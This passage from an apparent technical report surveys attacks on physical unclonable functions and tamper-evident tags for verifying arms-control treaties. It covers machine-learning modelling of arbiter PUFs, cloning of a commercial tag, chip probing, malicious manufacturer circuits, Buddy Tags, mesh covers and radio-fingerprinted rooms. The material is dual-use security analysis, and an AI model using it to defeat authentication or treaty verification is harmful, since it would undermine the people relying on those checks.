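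For 64 stages, a computer does the same with hundreds or thousands of inequalities. One common method, logistic regression, starts from guessed weights and calculates the sum s for every recorded challenge. It treats 1/(1 + eˢ) as the probability that the response is 1, then adjusts the weights in small steps to make the recorded responses as probable as possible.

Rührmair, Sehnke and colleagues (2010), in *Modeling Attacks on Physical Unclonable Functions*, needed only 640 responses to predict a simulated 64-stage arbiter PUF with 95% accuracy. The training took a hundredth of a second on one core of a PC that cost less than €1,000. With 2,555 responses, the accuracy rose to 99%. For a PUF with k stages and a share ε of wrong predictions, the number of responses needed was roughly

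N ≈ 0.5 × (k + 1)/ε.

Going from 64 to 128 stages squares the number of possible challenges but only doubles the number of responses an attacker has to record. If a chip sends its bits without scrambling them, three 256-bit responses are enough for the attacker's program to predict further bits with 95% accuracy. The program then gets about 13 of the next 256 bits wrong, far fewer than the 64 errors the Inspector in the earlier example would tolerate.

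These first results came from simulated chips. *PUF Modeling Attacks on Simulated and Silicon Data* (Rührmair, Sölter and colleagues, 2013) repeated them on ten FPGAs and ten custom chips, with 200,000 responses from each. The same formula held down to an error of about 1%. Reducing the error further took much more data, because real circuits deviate slightly from the additive model.

Ring-oscillator PUFs are also predictable if an attacker can see their responses, because a single ranking of the rings by speed determines the result of every comparison. A chip with 256 rings has 32,640 possible comparisons. In the 2010 study, a program given the results of about 14,000 of them, chosen at random, predicted the rest with 99% accuracy.

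### Several arbiters in parallel

Designers had already proposed the XOR arbiter PUF, which sends the same challenge to several arbiter PUFs and outputs 1 if an odd number of them give a 1. An attacker sees only this combined bit, not the individual outputs. Rührmair and colleagues could still predict the outputs of simulated 64-stage versions with 99% accuracy, but training took much longer with each added arbiter.

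| Arbiters | Recorded responses | Training time on one core |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,555 | 0.13 seconds |
| 4 | 12,000 | 3 minutes 42 seconds |
| 5 | 80,000 | 2 hours 8 minutes |
| 6 | 200,000 | 31 hours |

The time grows so fast because the software often gets stuck on wrong weights that no small adjustment improves, and has to start again from a new guess. For l arbiters with k stages each and N responses, the expected number of restarts is roughly proportional to (k + 1)ˡ/(l! × N). With 64 stages and the same amount of data, adding a sixth arbiter multiplies the expected restarts by about 65/6, or 11.

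More arbiters also make the response less reliable. The combined bit changes whenever an odd number of the individual bits change. If each of them changes with probability p, the combined bit changes with probability

(1 − (1 − 2p)ˡ)/2.

If each arbiter's bit changes 2% of the time (p = 2%), the combined bit changes 14% of the time with eight arbiters and 24% with 16. If eight arbiters like Lim's were heated as in those tests, about 28% of their combined responses would change, and an Inspector who allows 64 wrong bits out of 256 would reject the genuine chip about four times in five.

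Attackers also broke two related designs. One was the feed-forward arbiter PUF, in which extra arbiters inside the circuit control some of the stages, so the attacker doesn't know every setting. Logistic regression broke only simple versions, so Rührmair and colleagues used an evolutionary method, which generates many sets of weights, keeps those that best match the recorded responses and varies them at random. In its best run, it predicted the responses of a 128-stage version with eight feed-forward loops with 99% accuracy, using 50,000 recorded responses and a little over three hours of computation.

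The lightweight secure PUF sends a different challenge to each parallel arbiter. Training a model of a version with five arbiters of 128 stages took a million responses and 267 days on a single core. The training is easy to split across cores, so 120 similar cores would need a little over two days.

Rührmair and colleagues thought that a strong PUF with eight arbiters of 512 stages each was practical to build and would resist their attacks.

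### A commercial tag cloned from four readings

Meanwhile, companies sold strong PUFs in radio-frequency tags for access cards, payment wristbands, and anti-counterfeiting stickers for medicines and luxury goods. In 2015, Becker's *The Gap Between Promise and Reality* reported the first cloning of such a tag.

The tag contained one 64-stage arbiter PUF. For each bit of the response, the chip rearranged a challenge in four ways, ran a race with each version and combined the four results. Becker worked out the design from software the seller supplied for testing tags, without opening a chip.

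Becker collected 1,024 response bits from a tag in four exchanges, which took 172 milliseconds. Logistic regression on a laptop then took about 40 seconds to find weights that predicted 85.8% of the responses. This was almost as accurate as the tag, which repeated its responses only 87.5% of the time. The attack worked on all ten tags Becker tried.

To make the clone, Becker loaded the weights onto a programmable card that cost less than $25. The card had a simple 8-bit processor, so Becker rounded the weights to 5-bit numbers. About 20% of the card's responses then differed from those the seller's software expected, but genuine tags differed by about as much, and the software accepted the card. A thief would have to hold a reader within about 5 centimetres of a tag for a fifth of a second. Becker could read a card inside a wallet in a jeans pocket.

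The experiment also shows how much data an attacker can collect. Becker's reader gathered nearly 6,000 bits a second. A Host that queried a tag continuously at that rate for a year would collect about 190 billion bits.

### Finding the arbiters one at a time

Becker later attacked XOR PUFs with many more arbiters. The method extracts information from the noise in a response. If a bit changes when the same challenge is repeated, the two signals in at least one arbiter probably arrive at almost the same time. If it never changes, the two signals in every arbiter probably arrive at clearly different times.

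An attacker can therefore ignore the value of the bit and look for a set of weights that predicts which challenges will be unstable. A good model of a single arbiter predicts part of this pattern, even though the other arbiters add their own instability. The software finds the arbiters one at a time, so for a PUF with 128 stages it has to fit only about 130 numbers at once, and the effort grows roughly in proportion to the number of arbiters.

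Becker tested the method on simulated PUFs in which a single arbiter repeated its responses 98% of the time, and ran each attack on 16 processor cores.

| Arbiters, 128 stages each | Responses the PUF repeats | Recorded challenge-response pairs | Prediction accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 86% | 300,000 | 95% | 3.3 hours |
| 16 | 76% | 500,000 | 91% | 30.5 hours |
| 32 | 64% | 2,000,000 | 84% | 60 hours |

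Designers can't escape this attack by adding more arbiters, because a PUF with 32 is already too noisy to be of much use. Making each arbiter more reliable helps a little. When the simulated arbiters repeated 99.8% of their responses, the attack on a PUF with eight arbiters needed 2.5 million challenge-response pairs and about 17 hours.

Becker also combined the outputs of up to eight real tags to imitate larger PUFs. With all eight, each bit came from 32 races, and the attack took 13 minutes and used 400,000 pairs. The combined device was so noisy that predicting its output meant little, but the model of each tag was about 87% accurate.

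If the chip repeats each race and outputs the majority result, an attacker sees fewer unstable bits. *A novel reliability attack of Physical Unclonable Functions* (2024) describes this defence as effective against a group of existing reliability attacks, then proposes a new way of feeding measured reliability into a neural network to get around the defence.

### The designs of the 2020s

The interpose PUF (2018) inserts the output of one XOR PUF into the challenge of a second as an extra bit. Its designers expected two layers of eight arbiters each to be about as hard to attack as an ordinary XOR PUF with 12 arbiters, if the attacker didn't use reliability data. According to *Splitting the Interpose PUF* (2020), an attacker can model the two layers separately in about the time needed for the larger layer alone, which makes the two layers of eight roughly as strong as a single XOR PUF with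 eight arbiters.

Better learning methods have weakened the older designs further. In *Neural Network Modeling Attacks on Arbiter-PUF-Based Designs* (2022), Wisiol, Thapaliya and colleagues attacked XOR, feed-forward and interpose PUFs, in simulations and on real chips, with about a tenth of the data that earlier attacks needed.

Accuracy alone is a poor way to compare such results. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) recommends also reporting the smallest number of challenge-response pairs an attack needs to reach a given accuracy. Fei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks*, list such figures from two series of attacks. The attacks needed about 2,000 pairs to pass 90% accuracy on a plain 64-stage arbiter, and between 2.4 million and 20 million on an XOR PUF with seven arbiters. A reader as fast as Becker's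 could collect even 20 million pairs in less than an hour.

Fei and colleagues found no published attack on one recent design, the configurable tristate (CT) PUF. Depending on the challenge, it behaves as an arbiter, a ring oscillator or another type of ring circuit. It also uses its first output to alter the challenge for a second round.

Without trying to break the design, the researchers simulated more than a million circuits of each type. They selected those that gave the same response to a known challenge and checked whether these circuits also tended to agree on new challenges. For the plain arbiter, knowing one response raised the chance of guessing another from 50% to roughly 55 or 60%. The CT PUF also showed a measurable bias, so they concluded that it is not secure.

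The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. Twenty binary responses can form about a million combinations, so among a million simulated circuits, few will agree on many more than 20 responses. The method therefore measures how much the first few responses reveal, whereas practical attacks use thousands or millions of responses. The bias is a good reason to expect a successful attack, but nobody has published one yet.

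Other designs have also resisted attacks in their developers' own tests. Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi list a 2025 PUF made of randomly arranged nanowires. The AI attacks tested on it predicted its responses with less than 62% accuracy. At 62%, a forged 256-bit response would have 64 or fewer errors only about once in 140,000 attempts. But 62% is clearly better than guessing, so the responses are not fully independent, and a better method or more data might raise the accuracy. A book by Wisiol proposes another PUF that resists the modelling attacks known at the time.

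Nobody has yet published a successful attack on a few of the strong PUFs. This is weak evidence of security for a design only a few years old. Attackers broke the interpose PUF two years after its publication. Another feed-forward design, from 2020, went unbroken until 2024.

### Limiting what leaves the chip

A designer can instead try to keep useful data from the attacker. A controlled PUF surrounds a strong PUF with circuits that pass its responses through a one-way hash, a calculation that nobody knows how to reverse. The attacker sees only the hashed output and learns nothing useful about the delays from it.

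This protection works only if the attacker stays outside the chip. Someone who can tap the wires between the PUF and the hash circuit can collect unhashed responses and model them as before. Rührmair and colleagues considered this attack demanding, but still easier than measuring the delays directly.

The hash also needs error-free input, so the chip has to store helper data for an error-correcting code. Becker points out that a reliability attack can also use this data, so a controlled PUF doesn't prevent the attack.

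Becker suggested preventing anyone from sending the same challenge twice. The chip and the Inspector could each supply part of every challenge, so that neither controls it. But the Inspector would then need a software model of the PUF to calculate the responses, because a recorded list wouldn't cover unexpected challenges. Anyone who steals that model can impersonate the chip. The cloned tags used a similar system, in which every trusted reader needed a secret key to unlock the model stored on the tag.

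A PUF can also be made slow to read on purpose. Rührmair and colleagues mention memory-like PUFs with a very large number of independent random bits, so an attacker who reads some of them learns nothing about the rest. If such a chip held ten billion bits and released 100 a second, copying them all would take about three years. That would stop a thief with brief access, but a Host may keep a missile for much longer.

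*InterPUF* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2026) applies a restricted interface to packages that combine several small chips, called chiplets, on a shared silicon base. Signals race along different routes through the base, and a hash hides the results. In simulations, machine-learning attacks predicted 47% of the output bits correctly, no better than chance. But the design assumes a trustworthy enrolment and does not cover chiplets whose makers built in malicious functions.

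### Responses based on a hard problem

Cryptography offers a way to release responses openly without making them learnable. In the Lattice PUF, which Wang, Xi and Orshansky proposed around 2020, a weak PUF supplies a secret list of numbers s₁ to sₙ. Each challenge contains another list, a₁ to aₙ, and a number b. The chip calculates

b − (a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + aₙsₙ)

and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed number q. Its response is 1 if the remainder is closer to q/2 than to 0 or q, and 0 otherwise.

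For example, suppose q is 16 and the secret list is 3, 5. For the challenge list 2, 7 and b = 1, the chip calculates 1 − (6 + 35) = −40, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 16. This equals q/2, so the response is 1. A real design uses hundreds of secret numbers.

The calculation is the same as decrypting one bit in an encryption scheme based on a problem called learning with errors. A program that learned to predict responses to random challenges would therefore also break the encryption. This is much better evidence that the responses are hard to predict than a designer's failure to train a neural network to predict them.

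The result doesn't extend to an attacker who can choose the challenges. Such an attacker can keep the a values fixed and change b step by step until the response flips, which reveals the sum. With enough of these sums, the attacker can solve for the secret list using ordinary algebra. The designers therefore mix a counter into each challenge so that nobody can choose it freely. They also have to assume the attacker can't read the secret list inside the chip, because anyone who has the list can calculate every response.

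### Reading and copying a weak PUF

Modelling attacks don't apply to a typical weak PUF, which never releases its few responses. An attacker has to gain access to the memory cells or the key derived from them.

Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues (2013) made a second chip give the same response as an SRAM PUF they had built for the purpose. They used a focused ion beam, a laboratory tool that can cut away tiny parts of a circuit. Removing a little of one transistor in a memory cell can change the cell's starting state. A slide in *Invasive PUF Analysis* (Nedospasov, Helfmeier and colleagues, 2013) shows cells in the clone, each with one trimmed and one intact transistor. The altered memory still worked normally.

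To copy a practical key, an attacker would have to alter many cells. The scheme by Maes and colleagues derives a key from 1,536 start-up bits, and an unrelated chip would differ in about half of them, or 768. Error correction can handle about 15% wrong bits, or 230, so the attacker would still have to change about 540 cells. This is a lot of work for one copy, but a state could automate it.

Before making a copy, the attacker has to find out how the original cells start up. Silicon is transparent to infrared light, so an attacker can look into a working chip from the back, where no metal wiring blocks the view. Nedospasov and colleagues used the Seebeck effect, in which heating the junction between two materials produces a small voltage. They warmed one spot at a time with a laser, and the resulting change in the chip's current showed which transistors were on.

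In 2014, Tajik and colleagues directly measured the stage delays of an arbiter PUF by timing the faint infrared light its transistors emit when they switch. A few such measurements can replace thousands of recorded responses.

In 2021, Krachenfels and colleagues automated the search for secrets stored on chips. They varied a chip's supply voltage slightly while a laser scanned it. Transistors that are switched on change the reflected light in step with the voltage, so the scan produces a map of the stored bits. The team first scanned devices whose keys they knew, to train software to locate the key bits. They then used the software to recover unknown keys from other devices of the same type. They did this on three hardware platforms without knowing the layout of the chips. A Host with spare chips could practise the attack in the same way.

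Some attacks don't require opening the chip. *On the Effectiveness of the Remanence Decay Side-Channel to Clone Memory-based PUFs* (2013) describes one on devices that use the same memory for the PUF and for ordinary data. After a brief power failure, some cells keep their old data while others return to their start-up state. An attacker can work out the start-up pattern by comparing how the device behaves after different interruptions. Separate memory for the PUF would prevent this, but SRAM PUFs are so cheap because they share memory.

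Strong PUFs can also leak information through side channels. *Efficient Power and Timing Side Channels* extends power and timing measurements to XOR and lightweight PUFs. A chip's power consumption can reveal how many of its parallel arbiters produced a 1, a count that the combined response is meant to hide.

### Why copying the answers is enough

Helfmeier and colleagues reproduced the response of the memory cells themselves, but a Host seldom needs to do this. The Inspector receives only bits, so any device that returns the right ones will pass. To produce them, the Host needs a model of a strong PUF's responses or a weak PUF's key.

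Rührmair and colleagues note that a circuit simulating an arbiter PUF needs relatively few components and could fit into a replacement card almost indistinguishable from the original.

A strict time limit might catch a crude imitation such as Becker's card, which took 12.8 milliseconds to calculate 128 bits, or about 0.1 milliseconds per bit. A race in Lim's circuit took 50 nanoseconds. But a chip designed for the purpose could add 65 small numbers in less time than the race takes, so it would have to delay its answer to match the real circuit.

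### Coatings, sensors and ISO/IEC 20897

Physical attacks require access to the silicon, so some designers make the chip's covering part of the secret. In 2006, Tuyls and colleagues described a coating filled with randomly placed particles. Sensors in the chip's top layer measure the coating's capacitance, which depends on the particles, and the chip derives its key from the measurements. Drilling through the coating changes the measurements and destroys the key. *Modeling of Physical Unclonable Functions (PUF)* (Ferens, Dushku and Kosta, 2025), a review of 222 papers, describes a similar design in which a capacitance-measuring PUF surrounds a circuit like a cage.

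A coating on the front of a chip does not stop the infrared methods, which work from the back, so the protection has to cover both sides. Enclosures apply the same idea to whole modules.

Other chips carry sensors for light, heat or unusual supply voltages and erase their keys when they detect an attack. These sensors work only while powered, and only against changes their designers expected. A Host with many identical chips can sacrifice some of them to find out what triggers the sensors.

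ISO/IEC 20897 is an international standard for PUFs. Its first part, published in 2020, sets out security requirements, and its second, published in 2022, describes tests. A PUF should give steady responses that look random and differ between chips. It should also resist tampering, physical copying and mathematical modelling.

The requirements give buyers and evaluators a common checklist, but a PUF can do well on the statistical tests and still be easy to model. Fei and colleagues mention a reliability attack that broke XOR PUFs whose delay measurements had passed standard randomness tests. For modelling and tampering, an evaluation can cover only the attacks that the laboratory knows and has the resources to try. The laboratory also has to trust that the chips sold later match the samples it tested.

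### A circuit that only looks random

In 2013, Rührmair and van Dijk, and separately Ostrovsky and colleagues, examined what happens if the attacker is the PUF's manufacturer rather than someone trying to defeat an honestly designed PUF. A malicious PUF looks like a random physical circuit from the outside but follows a formula that its maker knows.

A manufacturer can fake an unclonable identifier using only ordinary cryptography. It gives each chip a secret key and a circuit that encrypts every challenge with that key, and the chip returns the result as its response. To imitate natural noise, the circuit changes a few bits each time, and it can change more when the chip is warm.

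Such a chip would do better on the usual statistics than many real PUFs. About half the bits would be 1s, and two chips with different keys would differ in about half their responses. An Inspector testing 10¹⁸ keys a second would need about ten trillion years to try every 128-bit key. A modelling attack would also fail, so the circuit might seem unusually secure.

If the Host makes the chips, it needs none of the attacks described above. It can build a chip that computes its responses from a key the Host knows, instead of from a PUF. The Inspector enrols this chip on a permitted missile, records thousands of challenge-response pairs and keeps them secret. The Host can put the same key in as many other chips as it likes, and each will answer every recorded challenge correctly. The manufacturer resistance that Gassend and colleagues described doesn't prevent this, because it applies only if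 the maker actually built a PUF.

By deliberately aging the memory cells, a manufacturer could still choose the contents of an SRAM PUF that has genuine cells and no suspicious circuit. Ferens and colleagues describe recent work in which researchers altered an SRAM PUF's start-up pattern this way. The researchers also proposed a countermeasure, but a Host that makes the chip could leave it out.

Protocol designers have found partial defences for other uses of PUFs. Rührmair and colleagues mention a few schemes for committing to a hidden value that are intended to remain secure even if the PUF is predictable. These schemes don't help an Inspector recognise a chip, because identification depends on the PUF being unpredictable.

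The Inspector could take some chips apart and compare their circuits with the agreed design. If 1% of a large batch were malicious, a random sample of about 300 chips would have a 95% chance of including at least one. The examiners would then have to recognise a small encryption circuit among millions or billions of transistors, many of which may belong to legitimate security functions. Taking a chip apart also destroys it, so the Inspector can never use this method on the chips that stay in service.

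If the Inspector's side makes the chips instead, the Host has to trust that the foreign circuits it attaches to its missiles don't record data or contain transmitters.

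## Tying an identifier to its item, from detached tags to sensing enclosures

Even if both sides trust a chip and nobody can copy its PUF, a correct response shows only that the PUF is present. The Host may have emptied the canister that carries it. A particle tag doesn't show whether the canister has been emptied either, even if the tag breaks apart when peeled off.

### A tag beside the warhead

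Nuclear warheads are especially hard to tag because the Host may refuse to let anyone attach anything to them. In the early 1990s, Sandia proposed a tag for missiles, the Buddy Tag, that stays near an item without touching it. *A Fresh Look at the Buddy-Tag Concept* (Glaser, DeLand and colleagues, 2016) describes how Sandia and Princeton University revived the idea for warheads. *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions* (DeLand, Glaser and colleagues, 2017) reports on a prototype.

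In the Buddy Tag scheme, the Inspector gives the Host one tag for each declared warhead. The Host keeps the tags near the warheads, perhaps in one room at each site, and sends a tag along whenever a warhead moves to another site. Any tag can accompany any warhead, whereas Fetter and Garwin had wanted tags that nobody could transfer between items unnoticed.

Verification depends on short-notice inspections. When the Inspector names a site, traffic in and out stops and the Host switches on the Buddy Tags there. Inspectors arrive within a day or two. They confirm that each Buddy Tag is genuine by checking its reflective particle tag, examine the case for tampering, and look at a light that shows whether the Buddy Tag has moved since the Host switched it on. Then they count the warheads by eye. If there are more warheads than valid Buddy Tags, the Host has broken the treaty.

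The Host has to switch on the tags quickly, because if the nearest other site is an hour's drive away, two hours would give the Host time to bring in extra tags first.

In an example from Glaser and colleagues, a Host declares 50 warheads at two sites but owns 60. It has only 50 tags, so at least one site must be short of tags. If the Host spreads the shortage over both sites, an inspection of either one reveals it. The Host does better to leave the whole shortage at one site. A random inspection then has a 50% chance of finding it. With ten sites the chance drops to 10%, and the Inspector needs 22 random inspections for a 90% chance of detection.

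Critics have asked whether a simple declaration would work as well. In this example it would, because if the Host had to state how many warheads were at each site at the moment of the inspection, and the numbers had to add up to 50, at least one number would be false. DeLand and colleagues reply that the tags give independent evidence that the warheads an Inspector sees belong to the permitted stockpile. They also argue, more convincingly, that tags could enforce a limit even if the Host refused to declare where its warheads were. If an Inspector came across warheads at an unexpected site, the tags beside them would show that they were legal.

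### Detecting a moved tag

The motion sensor has to detect a tag arriving by truck but not respond to passing forklifts or ventilation fans. DeLand and colleagues set a target for the tag to raise an alarm if it moves more than 1 metre and stay silent if it moves less than 0.75 metres, though they call these distances arbitrary.

The prototype combines a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, with a motion sensor that cost $8,600. The sensor contains accelerometers, gyroscopes and inclinometers, and its smallest measurable step is about 2 millionths of the acceleration due to gravity. A yellow light means the tag has not moved but hasn't yet run for the required time, green means it has passed, and red means it has moved.

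Calculating distance from acceleration is difficult because small errors build up. A constant error a produces a false displacement of ½at² after time t. If the error equals the sensor's smallest step, or about 0.00002 metres per second squared, the false displacement reaches 1 metre in a little over five minutes. After 24 hours it is

½ × 0.0000196 × 86,400² ≈ 73,000 metres.

The software therefore assumes that the tag is at rest until the acceleration passes a threshold, and only then starts tracking its position. A Host that can move a tag very smoothly could exploit this. One of the project's reviewers also warned that the Host could move a tag a little, turn it round and move it again in the same direction, so that the two movements would seem to cancel. The software can prevent this by using the gyroscopes to track rotation.

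Another reviewer suggested a satellite navigation receiver, which costs less than $20. It is accurate to about 2.5 metres, which is enough to tell one site from another, and its errors don't build up. But the signals are weak inside a bunker, and a Host could transmit false ones.

In sample recordings from 2016, the software distinguished a deliberate movement from background vibration. DeLand and colleagues give no error rates and write that more testing is needed to understand the tag's performance. The batteries lasted a little over 24 hours, which may be too short for a 48-hour inspection period. The case cost about as much as the sensor, so equipping thousands of warheads would cost tens of millions of dollars.

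### What the count leaves open

A successful inspection shows that every warhead the inspectors saw at the site had a tag. After enough random inspections, the Inspector can be fairly confident that the Host isn't keeping surplus warheads at declared sites. The scheme doesn't identify individual warheads, so the Inspector can't tell whether an object is the same one as last year, or even whether it is a warhead.

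A Host could therefore replace real warheads with mock-ups and hide the real ones elsewhere. Glaser and colleagues acknowledge that the basic scheme would miss this. The hidden warheads would have no tags, so the Host would have to keep them away from any site inspectors might visit. DeLand and colleagues suggest sealing the containers or taking radiation measurements of a random sample, but either step would bring back some of the intrusion the Buddy Tag was meant to avoid.

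If inspectors check only some of the bunkers at a site, the Host also has to commit each tag to a bunker or a warhead throughout the inspection. Otherwise it could use the tags from an unvisited bunker to cover a surplus in another.

The Inspector also has to be sure that no warheads leave between the announcement and the visit. Guarding the perimeter was easier with missiles, because few vehicles and buildings are large enough to hold one. A warhead fits into many more places, and the project did not work out how to monitor those places.

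### A mesh that supplies the key

For electronics, the Host may accept a much closer connection between identifier and item. Makers of cryptographic modules have long wrapped circuit boards in a fine conductive mesh. If a drill breaks one of the mesh's tracks, a monitoring circuit erases the secret keys. The circuit must run constantly, so it needs a battery, and the keys are lost when the battery runs out. One such IBM module is specified only for 10 to 35°C, and manufacturers ship these devices in insulated boxes with gel packs to avoid false alarms.

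In *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance*, Immler, Obermaier and colleagues describe a 2019 cover that needs no battery because its mesh is a PUF. Ordinary flexible circuit board factories can make the cover, unlike the team's 2018 version, an envelope that required a special manufacturing process.

The cover is about a quarter of a millimetre thick. Its 16 transmitting electrodes, in one layer, cross 16 receiving electrodes in another layer, forming 256 crossing areas. The electrodes wind back and forth, so each area contains about 1,800 tiny overlaps. Each overlap stores a little electric charge. The amount it stores, called its capacitance, varies slightly because the factory never etches two tracks exactly alike.

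When the device starts up, a chip under the cover measures the difference in capacitance between neighbouring transmitting electrodes at each receiving electrode. This gives 8 × 16 = 128 values. The chip sorts each value into one of 40 intervals, corrects errors with helper data and derives a key to decrypt the device's software and data. Each value contributes about 3.46 bits of min-entropy, so the cover provides about 440 bits if the values are independent.

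Drilling through the cover destroys the key even if the power is off, as with the chip coating that Tuyls and colleagues described. While the device runs, the key is in ordinary memory, so the chip keeps measuring the cover and erases the secrets if it detects damage.

### Holes and repairs

The tracks and the gaps between them are each 100 micrometres wide, so a 300-micrometre hole always cuts at least one transmitting and one receiving electrode. A 200-micrometre hole always cuts at least one electrode, but a 100-micrometre hole may miss them all. The researchers measured 115 covers and attacked several with small drills.

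| Attack | Values changed, out of 128 | Min-entropy lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 mm hole, no repair | At least 23 | 80 bits |
| 5 mm hole, tracks reconnected with copper wire | 18 | 62 bits |
| 0.3 mm hole, tracks reconnected | 8 | 28 bits |

The last column shows how many bits an attacker would still have to guess after reading all the undamaged values. Guessing 80 bits takes a great deal of computation, but 28 bits leave only about 200 million possibilities, which a computer can search quickly. A careful repair therefore preserves most of the key. Immler and colleagues made the 5 mm attack easier than it would be in practice by repairing some of the tracks from the inside before they fitted the cover. They also doubted that an attacker could do much through a single 0.3 mm hole.

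The chip also checks the total capacitance in each of the 256 areas, which would have exposed even the repaired holes. But this second check relies on a circuit raising an alarm, which an attacker might disable, whereas losing the key is a physical consequence of the damage.

Reading the capacitances through the cover would be hard. X-ray images showed the tracks clearly but gave no useful information about the capacitances. A fine measuring needle adds more than 20 femtofarads, while the capacitance of an area typically varies by only about 8 femtofarads from one cover to the next. A more ambitious attack would patch a hole with a matching piece cut from another cover. The team lacked the tools to try this, but a state would have them and could practise on spare covers.

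The cover ties the key to everything underneath it, so the Host can't replace a processor inside without either losing the key or repairing the cover very well. This protection begins only at enrolment. Immler and colleagues suggest enrolling a device again in the field if ageing changes its values. Under a treaty, the Inspector would have to control re-enrolment, because otherwise the Host could open the device, replace the contents, and fit and enrol a new cover.

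### Heat and size

Temperature affects both the capacitances and the measuring circuit. The team tested three covers between −20 and +60°C. Comparing neighbouring electrodes cancelled most of the change, and the remaining drift was less than 130 units on the circuit's scale. They made each interval about 500 units wide to allow for drift and noise. Wider intervals make the key more stable, but they yield fewer secret bits and make minor damage harder to detect.

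The enclosed electronics also have to be cooled. The cover leaves room for a heatsink underneath, but the heat still has to get out of the sealed package, and openings for air would let probes in. This matters for proposals such as flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which would enclose AI chips that each give off hundreds of watts.

The test cover was 14 centimetres square. A panel 1 metre square, large enough for one side of a warhead container, would have about 50 times the area, and a larger cover is more likely to have a broken track or a short circuit that makes it unusable. Finer tracks would detect smaller holes, and some factories can make them as narrow as 25 micrometres, but they would also increase the number of defects.

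### Proving a physical fact from a distance

An enclosure protects a key that the chip can use to answer the Inspector remotely. Ruhrmair, Martinez-Hurtado and colleagues (2015) tried to do without the key in *Virtual proofs of reality and their physical implementation*. In a virtual proof, one party proves a physical fact, such as an object's temperature, the distance between two objects, or the destruction of an object, to another party over a digital connection. The proving party needs no secret keys or trusted sensors at its own location. The researchers report successful proof-of-concept experiments for their optical and circuit-based versions.

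The Inspector first prepares "witness objects" and hands them to the Host, which may open and examine them. Rührmair's *Virtual Proofs of Reality*, an earlier version of the paper, explains how to prove a temperature. The witness object is a strong PUF whose responses change with temperature. At enrolment, the Inspector records responses to random challenges at several temperatures. Later the Host claims the PUF is at, say, 20°C. The Inspector sends some of the challenges recorded at 20°C and checks whether the responses match the recorded ones.

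The Inspector has to record responses in advance for every temperature the Host might claim. One check a day for ten years, with 20 challenges per check and ten possible temperatures, requires 3,650 × 20 × 10 = 730,000 recorded responses, which are easy to store. It is harder to ensure that nobody can predict the responses at one temperature from those at others, and modelling attacks have broken many electronic PUFs. Even a valid proof gives only the temperature of the witness object, which may differ from that of the warhead next to it.

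Rührmair also distinguishes possessing a PUF from having access to it. If the Host's site were closed to everything except the digital connection to the Inspector, a correct response would prove that the PUF was inside. A cash machine might come close to this condition, but a military base doesn't, so a correct response from a base proves only that the Host has access to the PUF somewhere, possibly through a relay.

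### Radio waves in a steel container

A relay is less useful if the PUF includes the items. In *Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments*, Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues (2023) turned a storage room into a PUF. Radio waves bounce off the walls and everything in the room, so the signal at a receiving antenna depends on where each object stands.

Their room was a steel container 6 metres long, 2.2 metres wide and 2.1 metres high, with empty steel drums standing in for warheads. They placed two antennas and 20 small motorised aluminium mirrors in the middle of the room. Each mirror could turn to 200 positions. A challenge sets the position of every mirror, and the response is the received signal strength at 100 frequencies between 3 and 9 gigahertz. One reading takes about 0.4 seconds.

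The Inspector visits once to install the equipment, record the responses to a secret list of random challenges, and seal the room. After that, the Inspector sends challenges from a distance and the Host must return each response within a short time limit. The Inspector compares a response b with the recorded response a by calculating

d(a, b) = √Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)²,

where i runs over the 100 frequencies. A large distance means that something has changed.

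Over four weeks, repeated readings of the undisturbed room stayed much closer together than responses to different challenges. Tobisch and colleagues counted a change as detectable if it raised the distance between readings more than three standard deviations above the average for the undisturbed room. Moving one drum by about 1 millimetre was detectable, and moving it by 7.5 millimetres had as much effect as removing it.

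That limit would be too strict for a single reading. If the distances follow a normal distribution, about one undisturbed reading in 740 exceeds it, so querying once a minute would cause about 700 false alarms a year. The Inspector would have to judge several responses together.

Radio waves at these frequencies also don't pass through steel, so if the Host opened a drum, replaced its contents and put it back within a millimetre of its original position, the fingerprint would hardly change. The defence is to query often, because a person in the room also disturbs the waves. Tobisch and colleagues suggest querying about once a minute.

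Frequent queries use up the secret list, since the Inspector can use each challenge only once. A full day of enrolment yields about 216,000 pairs, enough for 150 days at one query a minute. To make the list last longer, the Inspector can mix in random challenges with no recorded response, which the Host can't tell from real queries. If only one query in ten is real, the list lasts about four years. If the Host then gives false answers to 30 queries in a row, the chance that all 30 are decoys is about 4% (0.9^30).

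Any legitimate maintenance also changes the room, so the Inspector would have to return and enrol it again after each visit by the Host's technicians.

### Predicting or relaying the room's responses

A Host that could predict the responses could empty the room undetected. A mirror has to turn by about 44 degrees to make a detectable difference, so it has at least eight distinct positions, and 20 mirrors have 8^20, or about 10^18, combinations. Recording the responses to all of them, at 0.4 seconds each, would take about 15 billion years. According to Tobisch and colleagues, a full simulation would involve about a trillion unknowns, a thousand times more than the largest such simulations at the time, and the Host would have only seconds to finish.

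Machine learning is a more serious threat. The team trained several kinds of model on up to 1.28 million challenge-response pairs, and a neural network did best. With 16 to 20 mirrors and a million pairs, it couldn't predict responses well enough to pass, but its errors shrank steadily as the team added data. By extrapolation, it would need about 3 million pairs to break a room with 16 mirrors and 11 million for one with 20. Collecting them would take roughly two weeks for the first room and eight for the second.

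A Host that stores warheads for years has far more time than that. It operates the mirrors and antennas, so it can take its own readings between the Inspector's queries without leaving a trace. The demonstrated system would therefore probably fail within a few months. Tobisch and colleagues propose adding mirrors, because the amount of data the Host needs rises as a power of the number of mirrors. That growth is much slower than exponential, so a 15-year treaty would need a large safety margin.

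The Host could also try to build a duplicate room. To make that harder, the Inspector could bring in randomly shaped objects, such as balls of crumpled aluminium foil, just before sealing the room.

A relay gains the Host little if the original room stays in use, because the room gives correct responses only while the items are in place. A relay could help the Host if the room is movable. Tobisch and colleagues suggest that the Inspector could prepare a dedicated container and install it at the Host's site. If the items were fixed firmly enough, the Host might move the whole container to another base and forward the queries there. The steel walls would keep the new surroundings from affecting the signal. A time limit wouldn't reveal the move, because a signal travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond and the reading takes 400 milliseconds. The Inspector would know that the items were still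 in the container but not where the container was.

### Whose instrument takes the reading

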